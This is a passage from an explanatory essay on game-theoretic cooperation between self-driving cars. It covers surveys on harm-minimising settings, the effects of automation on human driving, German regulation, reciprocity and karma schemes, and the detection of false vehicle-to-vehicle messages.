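| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car under such a regulation? | Median 21, against 59 without it |

Even participants who imagined a relative in the car rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, with average ratings between 54 and 66. But they didn't want to own the car. Bonnefon and colleagues call this "the classic signature of a social dilemma", because people want others to contribute to safety while they themselves free-ride.

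The answers about regulation fit Gogoll and Müller's argument less well. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everybody, because it makes mutual cooperation possible. These participants mostly disliked the rule, and far fewer were keen to buy a car under it. Perhaps they didn't consider how the rule would protect them as pedestrians or from other people's cars, since the purchase scenarios cast them as passengers. They may also have wanted to keep control. A rule could be unpopular even if it serves people's interests in theory.

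Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if the rule puts buyers off, more people may die in conventional cars than the rule saves. As a made-up example, suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year if they drove all the traffic. Self-driving cars eliminate 80 per cent of the deaths in the traffic they replace, and a harm-minimising setting would raise that to 81 per cent. If half of traffic is self-driving, the setting saves five lives a year. But each percentage point of traffic that goes back to human drivers adds about eight deaths. The rule therefore causes more deaths than it prevents if it drives away more than about one buyer in eighty.

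The survey participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each, and they may not represent Americans in general. They rated hypothetical cars when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that such attitudes may not last. The more serious problem for near-crashes is that death was certain in the survey scenarios, whereas a driver who moves over to make room usually accepts a small chance of injury.

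Later researchers have asked about risk instead of certain death. In Krügel's representative survey in Germany, people looked at interactive pictures of traffic and chose how a self-driving car should steer. They were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which he takes as a sign that the social dilemma "may lessen in a context of risk". *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* also varies the likelihood of injury to drivers and pedestrians, and treats the choice of setting as a prisoner's dilemma. Approval of harm-minimising cars, at least, is not limited to American volunteers. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment with more than two million participants, most people wanted cars to save the larger group.

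If people object to dying for strangers but not to sharing small risks, they may buy a car that moves over by a metre even though they would not buy one that drives into a wall. Nobody seems to have tested this with real purchases.

### Deciding in advance

Choosing a setting also differs from driving because the owner does it calmly, perhaps years before an emergency. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) investigated whether this makes people more cooperative. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

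The dilemma was whether to turn on the air conditioning, which would make each participant more comfortable but harm the environment everyone shares. Some participants decided as if they were driving, while others programmed a self-driving car to decide for them. The programmers were more likely to leave the air conditioning off. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that this was true however selfish or selfless the participants considered themselves, and that follow-up experiments with larger samples confirmed it. According to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars.

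de Melo and colleagues think that programming in advance makes short-term rewards less prominent. Somebody sitting in a hot car wants to cool down at once, whereas somebody filling in a settings page can think about the wider consequences. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to defect feels smaller, although the payoffs have not changed.

Choosing a setting in advance could help with near-crashes, because any harm from making room still seems remote to the owner. But the participants in Bonnefon's surveys were also deciding in advance, and they still preferred cars that protected them. The surveys asked them to imagine their own deaths, which probably made the danger of cooperating vivid. The air conditioning experiments put only mild discomfort at stake, so they support the claim that people cooperate more when they plan than when they act on the spot, but don't show whether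 most would cooperate when their safety is at stake. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* also notes that owners may not get to choose the setting.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports a similar effect in a game where group members contribute to a common effort and all face a loss if they fail. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for the participants. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than humans. In an assurance game, a mistake like that could be enough to prevent cooperation.

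People tend to cooperate less with machines than with one another, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) cites human drivers' treatment of autonomous vehicles as an everyday example. In the study, agents based on large language models overcame the penalty when they behaved fairly, but not when they behaved selfishly or altruistically. A car that always gives way may therefore get little cooperation in return.

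### What driver assistance does to taking turns

Most cars that can brake or steer by themselves still have a human driver, and the automation may change what that driver is willing to do for others. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports a study of this in which 300 people drove small robotic cars over the internet. The cars were 6.5 centimetres long, with a top speed of about 0.3 m/s, and each driver saw the road through an onboard camera.

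Each of the 150 pairs played ten rounds, in which their cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road and drove towards each other. A car could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut its speed by 75 per cent. Each driver could earn up to $1.50 per round. Longer trips earned less, and drivers earned nothing if they crashed or took more than 30 seconds. Without assistance, this is a repeated game of chicken, and the two drivers can earn more by taking turns to give way.

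Shirado and colleagues compared four kinds of car. The first had only a collision warning. The second had automatic braking that stopped the car once when it got close to an obstacle. The third had automatic steering that took the car off the road at the last moment, and the fourth had both systems. Half the pairs of drivers could send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Fifteen pairs tried each of the eight combinations. The following table shows how often one driver gave way as part of taking turns, and how often drivers who could send messages sent them.

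| Assistance | Taking turns, no messages | Taking turns, with messages | Drivers who sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Without messages, automatic braking made people more considerate, raising the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent. The cars slowed down, so each driver had time to see what the other was doing. However, braking alone did not significantly increase turn-taking or reduce crashes. Drivers also needed messages to make a habit of giving way in return.

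Automatic steering had the opposite effect. Exactly one driver gave way in only 4.7 per cent of rounds without messages. Nearly everyone drove straight ahead, and faster, until the warning, and most then let the car swerve for them. Both cars swerved at once, leaving the road between them empty. There were significantly fewer crashes. Drivers rarely used messages, and by the time one did, the other had often already gone past.

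Part of the explanation is that automatic steering changed the payoffs. Suppose a driver earns 10 for an uninterrupted trip and loses 4 by swerving. Without assistance, two drivers who both go straight each earn 0. If their cars swerve automatically and each driver loses only 3, they each earn 7 instead.

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight, no assistance** | 0 | 10 |
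| **Straight, automatic steering** | 7 | 10 |
| **Swerve** | 6 | 6 |

With automatic steering, going straight is better whatever the other driver does, and Shirado and colleagues call the result a prisoner's dilemma. The term is slightly loose here, because two drivers who both swerve earn 6 each, less than the 7 each they get by both going straight. Only taking turns, which earns an average of 8, would be an improvement, and it would not be one if an automatic swerve cost less than 2. Drivers with automatic steering had good financial reasons to stop taking turns, since they earned more in the experiment than drivers in any other condition, including those who successfully took turns. Among pairs with messages, for instance, the average was about 65 cents a round with automatic steering and 56 cents without assistance.

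The cars with both systems provide a better test of whether assistance can also weaken a useful norm. An automatic swerve in these cars involved an extra stop and a loss of speed, so it cost more than a manual one, and taking turns was again the most profitable strategy. Yet drivers who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.7 per cent for those with just a warning. Money alone doesn't explain this well, although drivers had less reason to settle who should go first because they knew they could not crash head-on. Each figure comes from only fifteen pairs, so the behaviour of a few people noticeably affects it.

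Drivers liked the other driver more when that driver had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings. Higher earnings made them more satisfied with their own driving but not with the other driver. They therefore did not seem to value efficiency above everything else.

In a further experiment with 60 of the 300 people, Shirado and colleagues changed the assistance after five rounds. When they switched automatic steering on, drivers quickly began to swerve later, drive faster and send fewer messages. When they switched it off, drivers did not give way significantly more often than if it had stayed on, even though going straight could now cause a crash and cost them their earnings. The researchers conclude that restoring a norm may take time and effort. This result comes from fifteen pairs playing only five more rounds, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last.

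The experiment raises the possibility that drivers would have less reason to leave room for one another if every networked car could be relied on to avoid crashes by itself at the last moment. Shirado and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous cars with V2V could avoid this problem by acting under a central system, more or less as a single agent. Cars from rival companies would not have such a system unless the companies agreed on one or a government required it.

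### What German law requires

Germany, the first country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively, has made part of the choice for owners and manufacturers. In 2017 a government-appointed ethics commission published rules for automated driving that gave human life priority over animals and property, and prohibited cars from choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission had more difficulty with how many people would be hurt. It said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but also that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

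One passage of the commission's report comes close to Gogoll and Müller's argument. Nobody knows before an accident who its victims will be, so a program that reduces every road user's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later sacrifices. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Bracanović quotes its view that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other", and its complaint that a state-imposed setting would be "very paternalistic". The commission also rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself for others. Its members disagreed about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them, though they thought minimising the number of victims might be permissible there.

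The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 turned some of these rules into law. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce harm,
- gives human life the highest priority when harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, and
- does not weigh lives by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

The act leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting lives, but it doesn't require cars to save the larger group either. If a car must hit either five people or one, it is unclear from the act which the car's programmers should choose.

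A 2022 German decree is more specific about self-protection. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, it must not treat those people's protection as less important. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after a company representative said that Mercedes would program its cars to put their occupants first. The openly selfish setting in Gogoll and Müller's example is therefore illegal in Germany when lives are at stake, whether the owner or the manufacturer selects it.

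The rule was written for a car whose own occupants are in danger. In the example with the deer, the threatened car could not treat the lives in the next lane as worth less than those of its own passengers. The rule gives much less guidance for the car in the next lane, whose occupants are safe as long as it stays there. The general duty to "avoid and reduce harm" might require that car to move over, but the act does not specify how much risk a car must impose on its own passengers to help another car's.

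## Can repeated encounters sustain cooperation?

Even where the law does not require a car to move over for a rival company's car, its manufacturer may have a selfish reason to program it to do so. The two companies' cars will meet again, and next time the rival's car may be the one with room to move over.

Suppose that two cars keep meeting in the prisoner's dilemma from the first harm table. Each suffers 2 if both give way and 8 if both hold course. A car that holds alone suffers 1, and the other suffers 10. After every encounter there is a probability δ (delta) of another. Both cars give way until the other one holds course, and from then on they hold course for ever, a rule that game theorists call *grim trigger*. If neither car ever defects, each can expect a total harm of

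$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}$$

A car that defects at the first encounter suffers 1 then and 8 in every later one:

$$1 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 2 and 1 + 7δ, so giving way is at least as good as defecting if δ, the chance of meeting again, is at least 1/7, or about 14 per cent. This threshold is low because defecting saves one point once but loses six in every later encounter. If two cars that both held course suffered only 3 each, the threat would be weaker and δ would have to be at least 1/2.

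The end of the series also has to be uncertain. If both companies knew which encounter would be the last, neither would have a reason to give way in it, or therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, summarise the classic *folk theorem*. If players care enough about the future, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it leaves each of them no worse off than if the others did their worst. In the harm table, this means any outcome in which each car's average harm is at most 8. Two cars that always hold course meet this condition, and so does a lopsided arrangement in which B always gives way and A does so only every other time. The average harm is then 1.5 for A and 6 for B, which B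 accepts because its alternative is an average harm of 8.

### Tit-for-tat and misread moves

Under permanent punishment, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Under a milder rule, *tit-for-tat*, a car gives way in the first encounter and then copies what the other car did last time. Tit-for-tat became famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the harms above, a car facing a tit-for-tat opponent also does best by always giving way if δ is at least 1/7.

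But tit-for-tat works badly when there are errors. Suppose both cars follow it, and A gives way but B's software wrongly records that A held course. At the next encounter, B holds and A gives way. At the one after that, A holds and B gives way, because each copies the other's last move. They keep alternating, with an average harm of 5.5 each instead of 2, until another error either restores cooperation or makes both hold. Over a long enough series, however rare the errors are, the cars end up in each of the four cells of the table a quarter of the time, just as they would if both chose by tossing a coin, and their average harm is 5.25 each.

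A more forgiving version overlooks some defections. If each car ignores half of them at random, a misreading causes only one retaliation on average. But a deliberate defector also escapes half its punishment, so δ must be twice as high, at least 2/7. Some forgiveness seems unavoidable in near-crashes, since a car that tries to give way on ice can look just like one that holds course.

### Taking turns at a junction

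In *Cooperation Dynamics in Multiagent Systems*, Nidamanuri, Sathi and Shaik (2024) argue that tit-for-tat often copes poorly with large and changing groups of vehicles. They say the same of win-stay lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. They propose altering the rewards so that what is good for one vehicle is also good for the group.

An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Cooperation Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sathi, Shaik and Nidamanuri, 2023), shows how this could work for two players. The players gain by taking turns only if their total reward is higher when one gives way than when both do. For example, suppose two cars keep meeting at a junction. If both wait, each loses 4 seconds. If both push in, each loses 5. If only one waits, it loses 6 seconds and the other loses none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but if the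 cars take turns waiting, each loses only 3 seconds on average.

Each car still has to prefer its next turn at waiting to a permanent quarrel. Let *T* be the payoff for holding alone, *S* for giving way alone and *P* for both holding. Taking turns is then stable if

$$\delta > \frac{P-S}{T-P}$$

which is 1/5 for the junction. (The workshop paper prints a different denominator, but its own equations lead to this one.)

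Sathi and colleagues demonstrated the idea with simulated go-karts that alternate at a crossing. In another demonstration, three video-game characters took turns sacrificing themselves to a dragon so the others could escape, and they succeeded about as often as when the same character usually died. The researchers built the alternation into the characters' behaviour and report no cooperation rates, so neither demonstration shows that selfish players would choose to take turns. They also extended the theory to an intersection with an unlimited number of vehicles, where none get through if too many move at once.

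Turn-taking suits junctions, where someone has to wait anyway. It would work poorly in the near-crash table, where each car's average loss would be 5.5, compared with 2 if both always gave way. The game also differs from a real crash because its characters came back to life for the next round.

### Why two private cars fail the test

Two privately owned cars will almost never have at least a 14 per cent chance of another encounter. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) observe in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* that drivers rarely meet the same vehicle again even at intersections, and near-crashes are much rarer. If a car has ten more near-crashes in its life, each with a car drawn at random from a million local ones, the chance that it faces the same opponent again is about 1 in 100,000.

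The two cars might not recognise each other even then, since V2V systems can protect owners' privacy by changing the pseudonyms that cars broadcast. A victim that goes down the bank may also be too damaged to retaliate, so the worse the crash, the weaker the threat of retaliation from that car.

### The fleet as the player

Unlike two individual cars, two companies' fleets in the same city may meet thousands of times a day. Losing a car does not end the game, and one software update changes how all of a company's cars behave. So if each company treats the other as a single player, the chance of another encounter is close to one.

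*Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) gives a mathematical reason to look at fleets rather than single cars. It analyses a prisoner's dilemma in a population so large that each player sees only what share of the others defects. Players can punish a sizeable group that defects, but not an individual, because one defector doesn't visibly change the share. Among self-driving cars, a fleet that switches to holding course would be such a group.

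The rival still has to notice. If it starts to retaliate only after *n* defections, the condition for cooperation becomes

$$\delta^n \ge \tfrac{1}{7}$$

With *n* = 100, δ has to be at least 98.1 per cent. Two large fleets would easily meet this threshold at merges and junctions. But if they had only ten near-crashes a year with each other, and it took a hundred to tell a selfish policy from bad luck, punishment would begin only after ten years. Companies may not stay in this business that long. General Motors, for example, stopped funding the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024.

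Rivals would therefore know far more about how a fleet merges than about how it behaves in an emergency, and its merging may not predict its emergency behavior. A considerate human driver may make room in an emergency out of habit, but a company can write separate rules for merging and for the last 1.5 seconds before an impact. If a single machine-learning system handles both, some cooperative behavior might carry over, but nobody seems to have tested this. Even human habits can be fragile. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, drivers stopped taking turns once automatic steering protected them.

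### Templeton's club of cooperators

In 2020 Brad Templeton, an entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car project, proposed that developers use this kind of reciprocity to enforce a traffic code of their own. He points out in *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* that there are about a billion human drivers, but there will probably be no more than a hundred or so driving systems worldwide. Their developers could meet regularly in one room to agree on courtesies, such as leaving gaps for merging cars, and refine them.

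If a car breaks the agreement, the car it cut off records the offender's type and shares it. Every fleet in the club stops yielding to that type until its developer changes the software. In Templeton's example, one EvilCar cuts off a Cruise, and Tesla, Zoox and Waymo cars stop making room for EvilCars. Human drivers could also join in, since the cars can read licence plates and would stop yielding to a driver only after several selfish moves. The scheme does not require V2V.

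Templeton makes an exception for a fleet with the majority of cars on the road, and the harm table shows why. Suppose one company has 90 per cent of the cars and its rival has the rest. If cars cooperate within their own fleet but hold course against the other fleet, the large fleet's average harm rises from 2 to 2.6 and the small fleet's from 2 to 7.4. This conflict harms the small fleet much more, so its company will probably give in.

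**Attributing blame** is harder than Templeton's examples suggest. A car that refuses to make room may have seen a cyclist hidden from the other car. Its brakes may have failed, or a person may have been driving. Templeton suggests that developers upload apparent infractions and review them with more data, and that a car that drove selfishly because of an emergency can prove it afterwards. But the best evidence would be the accused company's own recordings, and the employees Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed regarded such records as a competitive advantage.

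Retaliation can also hurt people who had no say in the software. Templeton limits it to withdrawing courtesies, and says the cars would do nothing illegal. At a merge, this delays EvilCar's passengers by a few seconds. In a near-crash, it could kill them and the people in the car that retaliates. The threat would also not be believable in chicken, because when the other car holds course, a car loses 100 by holding course too and only 10 by giving way.

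The club could instead punish emergency defections in ordinary traffic. Suppose a company considers one point of harm to its customers as bad as an hour of delay, and a refused merge delays a car by ten seconds. Then 360 refused merges cancel out what the company gained by holding course in one near-crash, and a fleet of a few thousand cars might be refused that many in a day. The company would have a reason to make room in emergencies even if cooperating at merges did not otherwise lead it to do so. Its rivals would still have to establish that it defected.

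Finally, companies could use the same punishments against a newcomer. If the established fleets refuse to yield to its cars, its customers will have slow journeys even if it has done nothing wrong. Templeton says the club must not gang up on outsiders or slow down people who get nothing in return. Preventing this is the one task he leaves to regulators. They would have to check both the rules and the evidence behind each punishment, which makes the scheme less self-governing than it first appears.

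### When strangers do the punishing

Templeton's club is an example of *community enforcement*, in which a player who cheats one partner is punished by others. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that this can sustain cooperation among self-interested players who keep changing partners. In one version, each player carries a visible label, such as a reputation or a licence. A player who cheats gets a bad label, and later partners punish them for it. The name of the company that wrote a car's software would be a natural label.

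Kandori also showed that a community can sustain cooperation without labels, even if its members know only what has happened to them. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe how this works in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who meets a defector defects against every later partner, and those partners do the same, so defection spreads by contagion. Players cooperate because they fear setting off this spread. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate direct punishment with small groups, whose members can observe one another accurately, and contagion with large ones.

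Contagion would work badly for cars. Suppose a million cars meet in random pairs, and one of them wrongly concludes that another has defected. The number of hostile cars roughly doubles each round at first. About 65 per cent of all cars are hostile after 20 rounds, and more than 98 per cent after 22. The threat is also too slow to deter anyone in a near-crash, since the first defector would go through about twenty near-crashes before meeting a hostile car. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that Kandori's model and many later ones exclude errors, and that several others sustain cooperation only if errors are vanishingly rare.

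Labels work better, but someone has to recognise a defection. Elokda and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the players' needs are private. If a car claims to be in a hurry and another car yields, nobody can tell whether the claim was true.

### Karma: yield now, go first later

Elokda commented under Templeton's article that reciprocity across a whole population of cars is much more complex than the textbook repeated prisoner's dilemma, and mentioned an alternative that he and others were developing at ETH Zurich. In the *karma game*, which Censi and colleagues had published the year before, a car earns tokens by yielding and spends them to go first. Cars don't have to remember or recognise each other, because each car's balance summarises how it has treated all the others.

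When two cars reach an intersection, each bids some or all of its karma tokens. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. No car can hold more than 12 tokens, so the winner pays only as much as the other car has room for. If A and B each have 9 tokens and A outbids B by 6 to 2, A goes first but pays only 3, leaving A with 6 and B with 12. The total number of tokens never changes. Censi and colleagues suggest that the cars could keep these accounts on a blockchain, without a referee.

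A car can still exaggerate its urgency, but this uses up tokens it may need later, whereas MuCCA's cars could inflate their priority factor without giving anything up.

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods, with about 100 encounters per car. Each car had a 50% chance of being urgent in any encounter. An urgent car lost 3 points if it waited, while a car in no hurry lost nothing. If a coin toss decides who waits, the average loss is 1.5 points per encounter. A planner who knows which cars are urgent can halve this to 0.75, because an urgent car then waits only if both are urgent.

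The result of the karma game depended on how much weight each car gave to its next encounter compared with the current one.

| Weight on the next encounter | Result at the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | Urgent cars bid everything; inefficient, but better than a coin toss |
| 0.4 or more | More efficient than a fixed bid of one token whenever urgent |
| 0.8 | Costs most evenly spread among the cars |
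| 0.85 | Closest to the all-knowing planner in both efficiency and fairness |

At weights above 0.4, karma also spread the burden more evenly than a planner that considered only urgency. For weights of 0.9 and above, Censi and colleagues weren't sure their calculation had found true equilibria.

### From simulated junctions to people and chargers

The 2022 study by Elokda and colleagues comes closer to emergencies, because its 200 simulated users seldom had urgent needs, but waiting was ten times as bad for them when they did. If they valued the future, karma again came close to the best possible efficiency. If they cared only about the present and paid each other directly, karma did no better than a coin toss, because everyone bid everything and all the karma ended up with one user at a time. Sharing each payment among the whole population helped.

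The users could usually foresee an urgent need, such as a trip to the airport the next day, and saved karma for it, but nobody can foresee a particular near-crash and save for it.

People can use karma too, although less skilfully than the theory assumes. For *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues recruited 400 people online, in groups of 20, to bid against random partners for 50 rounds. About 90 per cent did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped taking part. People typically erred by bidding too much when little was at stake. The gains were, if anything, largest when urgent needs were rare but severe and people had only two bids to choose from. This is mildly encouraging for a system that would have to work in an emergency. The paper also cites a real system of this kind, in which American food banks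 bid "shares" for donated food.

Later work has mostly moved away from encounters between two cars. *CARMA* (2022) applies karma to commuters who want a fast lane through a bottleneck. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the rules to bids on many resources at once. In *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026), simulated drivers bid for places at a charging station. On average, they gained more than when the station served whoever came first or had the earliest deadline. Drivers with urgent trips waited much less than under the deadline rule, though the average wait was longer.

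### Should a car pay for room in an emergency?

Karma works fairly well in a near-crash where one car needs room and its neighbour can provide it at little risk. The first car bids high, the second bids low, and the second car's company earns tokens that its cars can use later. This takes only one exchange of messages. But if both cars face a fatal crash, each should bid its whole balance, since no later journey is worth saving tokens for. The car with more tokens then wins even if it is in less danger, so a passenger could lose priority because her car had spent its tokens getting her to work.

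In *Introducing Fairness in Lane-Free Traffic*, Chavoshi, Ferrara and Kouvelas (2024) keep karma out of that decision. Their preprint models a road without lanes, where a threat-detection program groups cars that are on course to collide. One controller then plans the whole group's movements, and every plan must keep the cars a safe distance apart. Karma affects only how far each car departs from its preferred speed. Each car's share of the priority is proportional to its bid, so with bids of 6 and 2 the first car gets three quarters. A car with no karma still gets room, but it may have to do more of the braking.

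## Can a car check what another car says?

A car that bids karma for priority gives something up, but it can send most V2V messages without giving up anything, so the receiving car needs another reason to believe them. A digital signature shows that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. But a car with working brakes can still send "I cannot brake" with a valid signature. *VeReMi Extension*, which introduced a widely used set of simulated V2V messages, also notes that an authentic message is not necessarily correct.

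### Certificates and pseudonyms

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the certificate system designed for a V2V mandate that the US government proposed in 2017. Each car uses a long-term certificate to obtain many *pseudonym certificates*, and signs its broadcasts with one of these at a time. A receiver can tell that the sender belongs to the system, but not which car it is.

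Cars would change pseudonyms often, for example every five minutes, to make tracking harder. At full size, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, or about a thousand per vehicle. Several organisations would share the work, and at least two would have to collude to track a car.

Changing pseudonyms also prevents other cars from penalizing a car for an earlier lie. But a certificate could still name the company that wrote the car's software without identifying the car, and community enforcement would need that label. The label would reveal little about the owner of a car in a large fleet, but a lot about someone who owns the only such car in a village.

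### How a car can spot a false message

Misbehaviour detection looks for correctly signed messages that conflict with physics, with the receiver's sensors or with other cars' messages.

Some physical tests need only one message. If a radio reaches 800 metres, a sender that claims to be two kilometres away must be wrong. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) also compares the sender's claimed distance with an estimate from the radio signal, and drops the message if

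$$|d_{claimed} - d_{estimated}| > \tau\, d_{estimated}$$

where τ (tau) is the tolerance. Suppose τ is 20 per cent and the estimate has a standard error of 10 per cent. About one honest message in 19 then fails the test, so an honest car that sends ten a second fails roughly every two seconds. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* therefore doesn't penalise senders whose messages fail, because an earlier version with penalties reduced the trust scores of honest cars. The test is also useless for forwarded reports, since the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

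Other tests compare consecutive messages. If a car reports a speed of 30 m/s and sends ten messages a second, each reported position should be about three metres beyond the last. If they are two metres apart, either the positions or the speed must be wrong. *VeReMi* (2018), the predecessor of the dataset above, found that a range test and a speed test catch different false messages, so using both makes sense.

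*Physics Joins AI*, a 2025 preprint by Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, combines such rules with a small neural network. The rules use the last two messages from a car, and the network uses the last five. Each produces a verdict and a confidence level, and if the verdicts differ, the car accepts the one with the higher confidence. For example, if the rules classify a message as genuine with 60 per cent confidence and the network classifies it as false with 90 per cent, the car treats it as false.

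A receiver can also check a message against its own radar and cameras. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, so it would expose a neighbour that claims to be ten metres further back than it is. But this requires a clear view of the neighbour, and V2V is most valuable when that view is blocked.

To check a report about something it can't see, a car has to compare reports from several cars. *CATS* (2025) looks for reports that disagree with the majority and combines this with the senders' reputations. But a majority is good evidence only if its members are independent. If four of the five cars that can see a junction run the same company's software, they may all make the same false report. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers the harder case in which no other car can be trusted from the start. In simulations of cars sharing laser-sensor data, its method needed an average of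 2.5 extra comparisons per frame, while two earlier methods needed about 7.

### How well do the detectors work?

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, used the VeReMi data to test a detector that learned by trial and error. They also deleted some values at random, as might happen with a faulty sensor or a poor connection. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of false messages the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

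| False message | Complete data | One value in five missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| True position plus a fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| True data sent late | 0.82 | 0.78 |

A score of 0.58 could mean, for instance, that the detector catches 58 per cent of the false messages and that 42 per cent of its alarms are mistaken. Sedar and Kalalas don't report false alarms separately. Scores stayed at 0.80 or above when the gaps followed a pattern instead of being completely random. But senders that used the gaps to disguise false speeds deceived the detector in 58 to 78 per cent of attempts. They deceived a simpler detector, which had usually coped worse with ordinary gaps, in at most 35 per cent.

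Even a very low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance in traffic. Suppose a detector misses 0.2 per cent of false messages and flags 0.05 per cent of true ones, about as good as the best results on simulated data. A car with 20 neighbours receives 200 messages a second, so it gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If one message in 1,000 is false, about a third of alarms are false. In the VeReMi simulations, 30 per cent of the vehicles misbehave, so alarms look much more reliable there than they would be on a road where nearly everyone is honest.

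The newest public dataset, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), is more realistic. It simulates traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, imperfect sensors and changing pseudonyms. Its 15 kinds of false message include feigned braking, and they are harder to detect than those in *VeReMi Extension*. However, the dataset labels small deviations from the truth as legitimate, so a detector trained on it may miss slight exaggerations by a company's cars. It also contains no false claims about braking ability, occupants or intended paths, which are the lies a selfish company would have most reason to program.

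Detection scores also weight every missed message equally, although one may cause an unnecessary slowdown and another may make a car swerve into a ditch. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) addresses this by recording what the receiving vehicle decides and what then happens in traffic. Work on detection is at least no longer limited to simulation. *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025), from the French research institute IRT SystemX, describes work with Renault's Ampere and other companies that includes misbehaviour detection.

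### Reporting and revocation

A car that detects a false message can ignore it and report the sender. In the American design, reports go to a *misbehaviour authority*, which looks for patterns and decides whether to exclude a car. With the help of the other organisations, it links the reported pseudonym to the rest of that car's certificates. To exclude the car, the authority refuses it new certificates and publishes a revocation list so that other cars ignore its messages. One entry on the list covers all of a car's pseudonyms.

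*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) examines alternative protocols in which the authority broadcasts an order and a secure component inside the offending car deletes all the car's pseudonyms. Either way, the car can keep sending false messages until news of the revocation arrives. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggests that cars might contact the certificate system once or a few times a day, but says this may be too slow when lives are at stake.

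Revocation is designed for individual cars that are faulty or hacked. If a company programs its whole fleet to lie, the authority has to revoke every car. In the American design, a car with little storage might keep only the 10,000 most important entries on the revocation list, far too few for a fleet of 100,000. The authority might also hesitate because other cars would then ignore the fleet's true hazard warnings too. Making the company change its software would be more sensible.

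Brecht and colleagues' system is also based on a risk assessment that assumed V2V would only warn drivers. On that assumption, false messages would make collisions no more likely than without V2V, and the main danger was that annoyed drivers would switch the system off. The assessment does not cover cars that brake or swerve in response to a message.

### What can a car check?

The table sorts private information by how easily a neighbouring car could check it during an encounter.

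| Information | Possible check | How reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed, current braking | Radar, cameras, consecutive messages | Good with a clear view |
| Hazard out of sight | Other cars' reports | Depends on having independent witnesses |
| Braking ability | Past braking, road surface, a signed test result | Partial |
| Load | Type of vehicle, how it accelerates | Partial |
| Harm without help | Distance to the obstacle and closing speed | Partial |
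| Intended path | Whether the car starts to follow it | Poor until it moves |
| Occupants | A camera view through the window | Very poor |

If a car braked at 6 m/s² a minute ago on the same road, its neighbours have reason to doubt a claim that it can manage only 3 m/s². But if they have never seen it brake hard, they know little about its limit, and a workshop test from last month doesn't show how well it can brake on today's ice. A neighbour that sees the obstacle can also partly check the MuCCA priority factor, K, because it can calculate how hard the other car must brake, but it can't tell whether that car's brakes are capable of it.

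### When silence gives a car away

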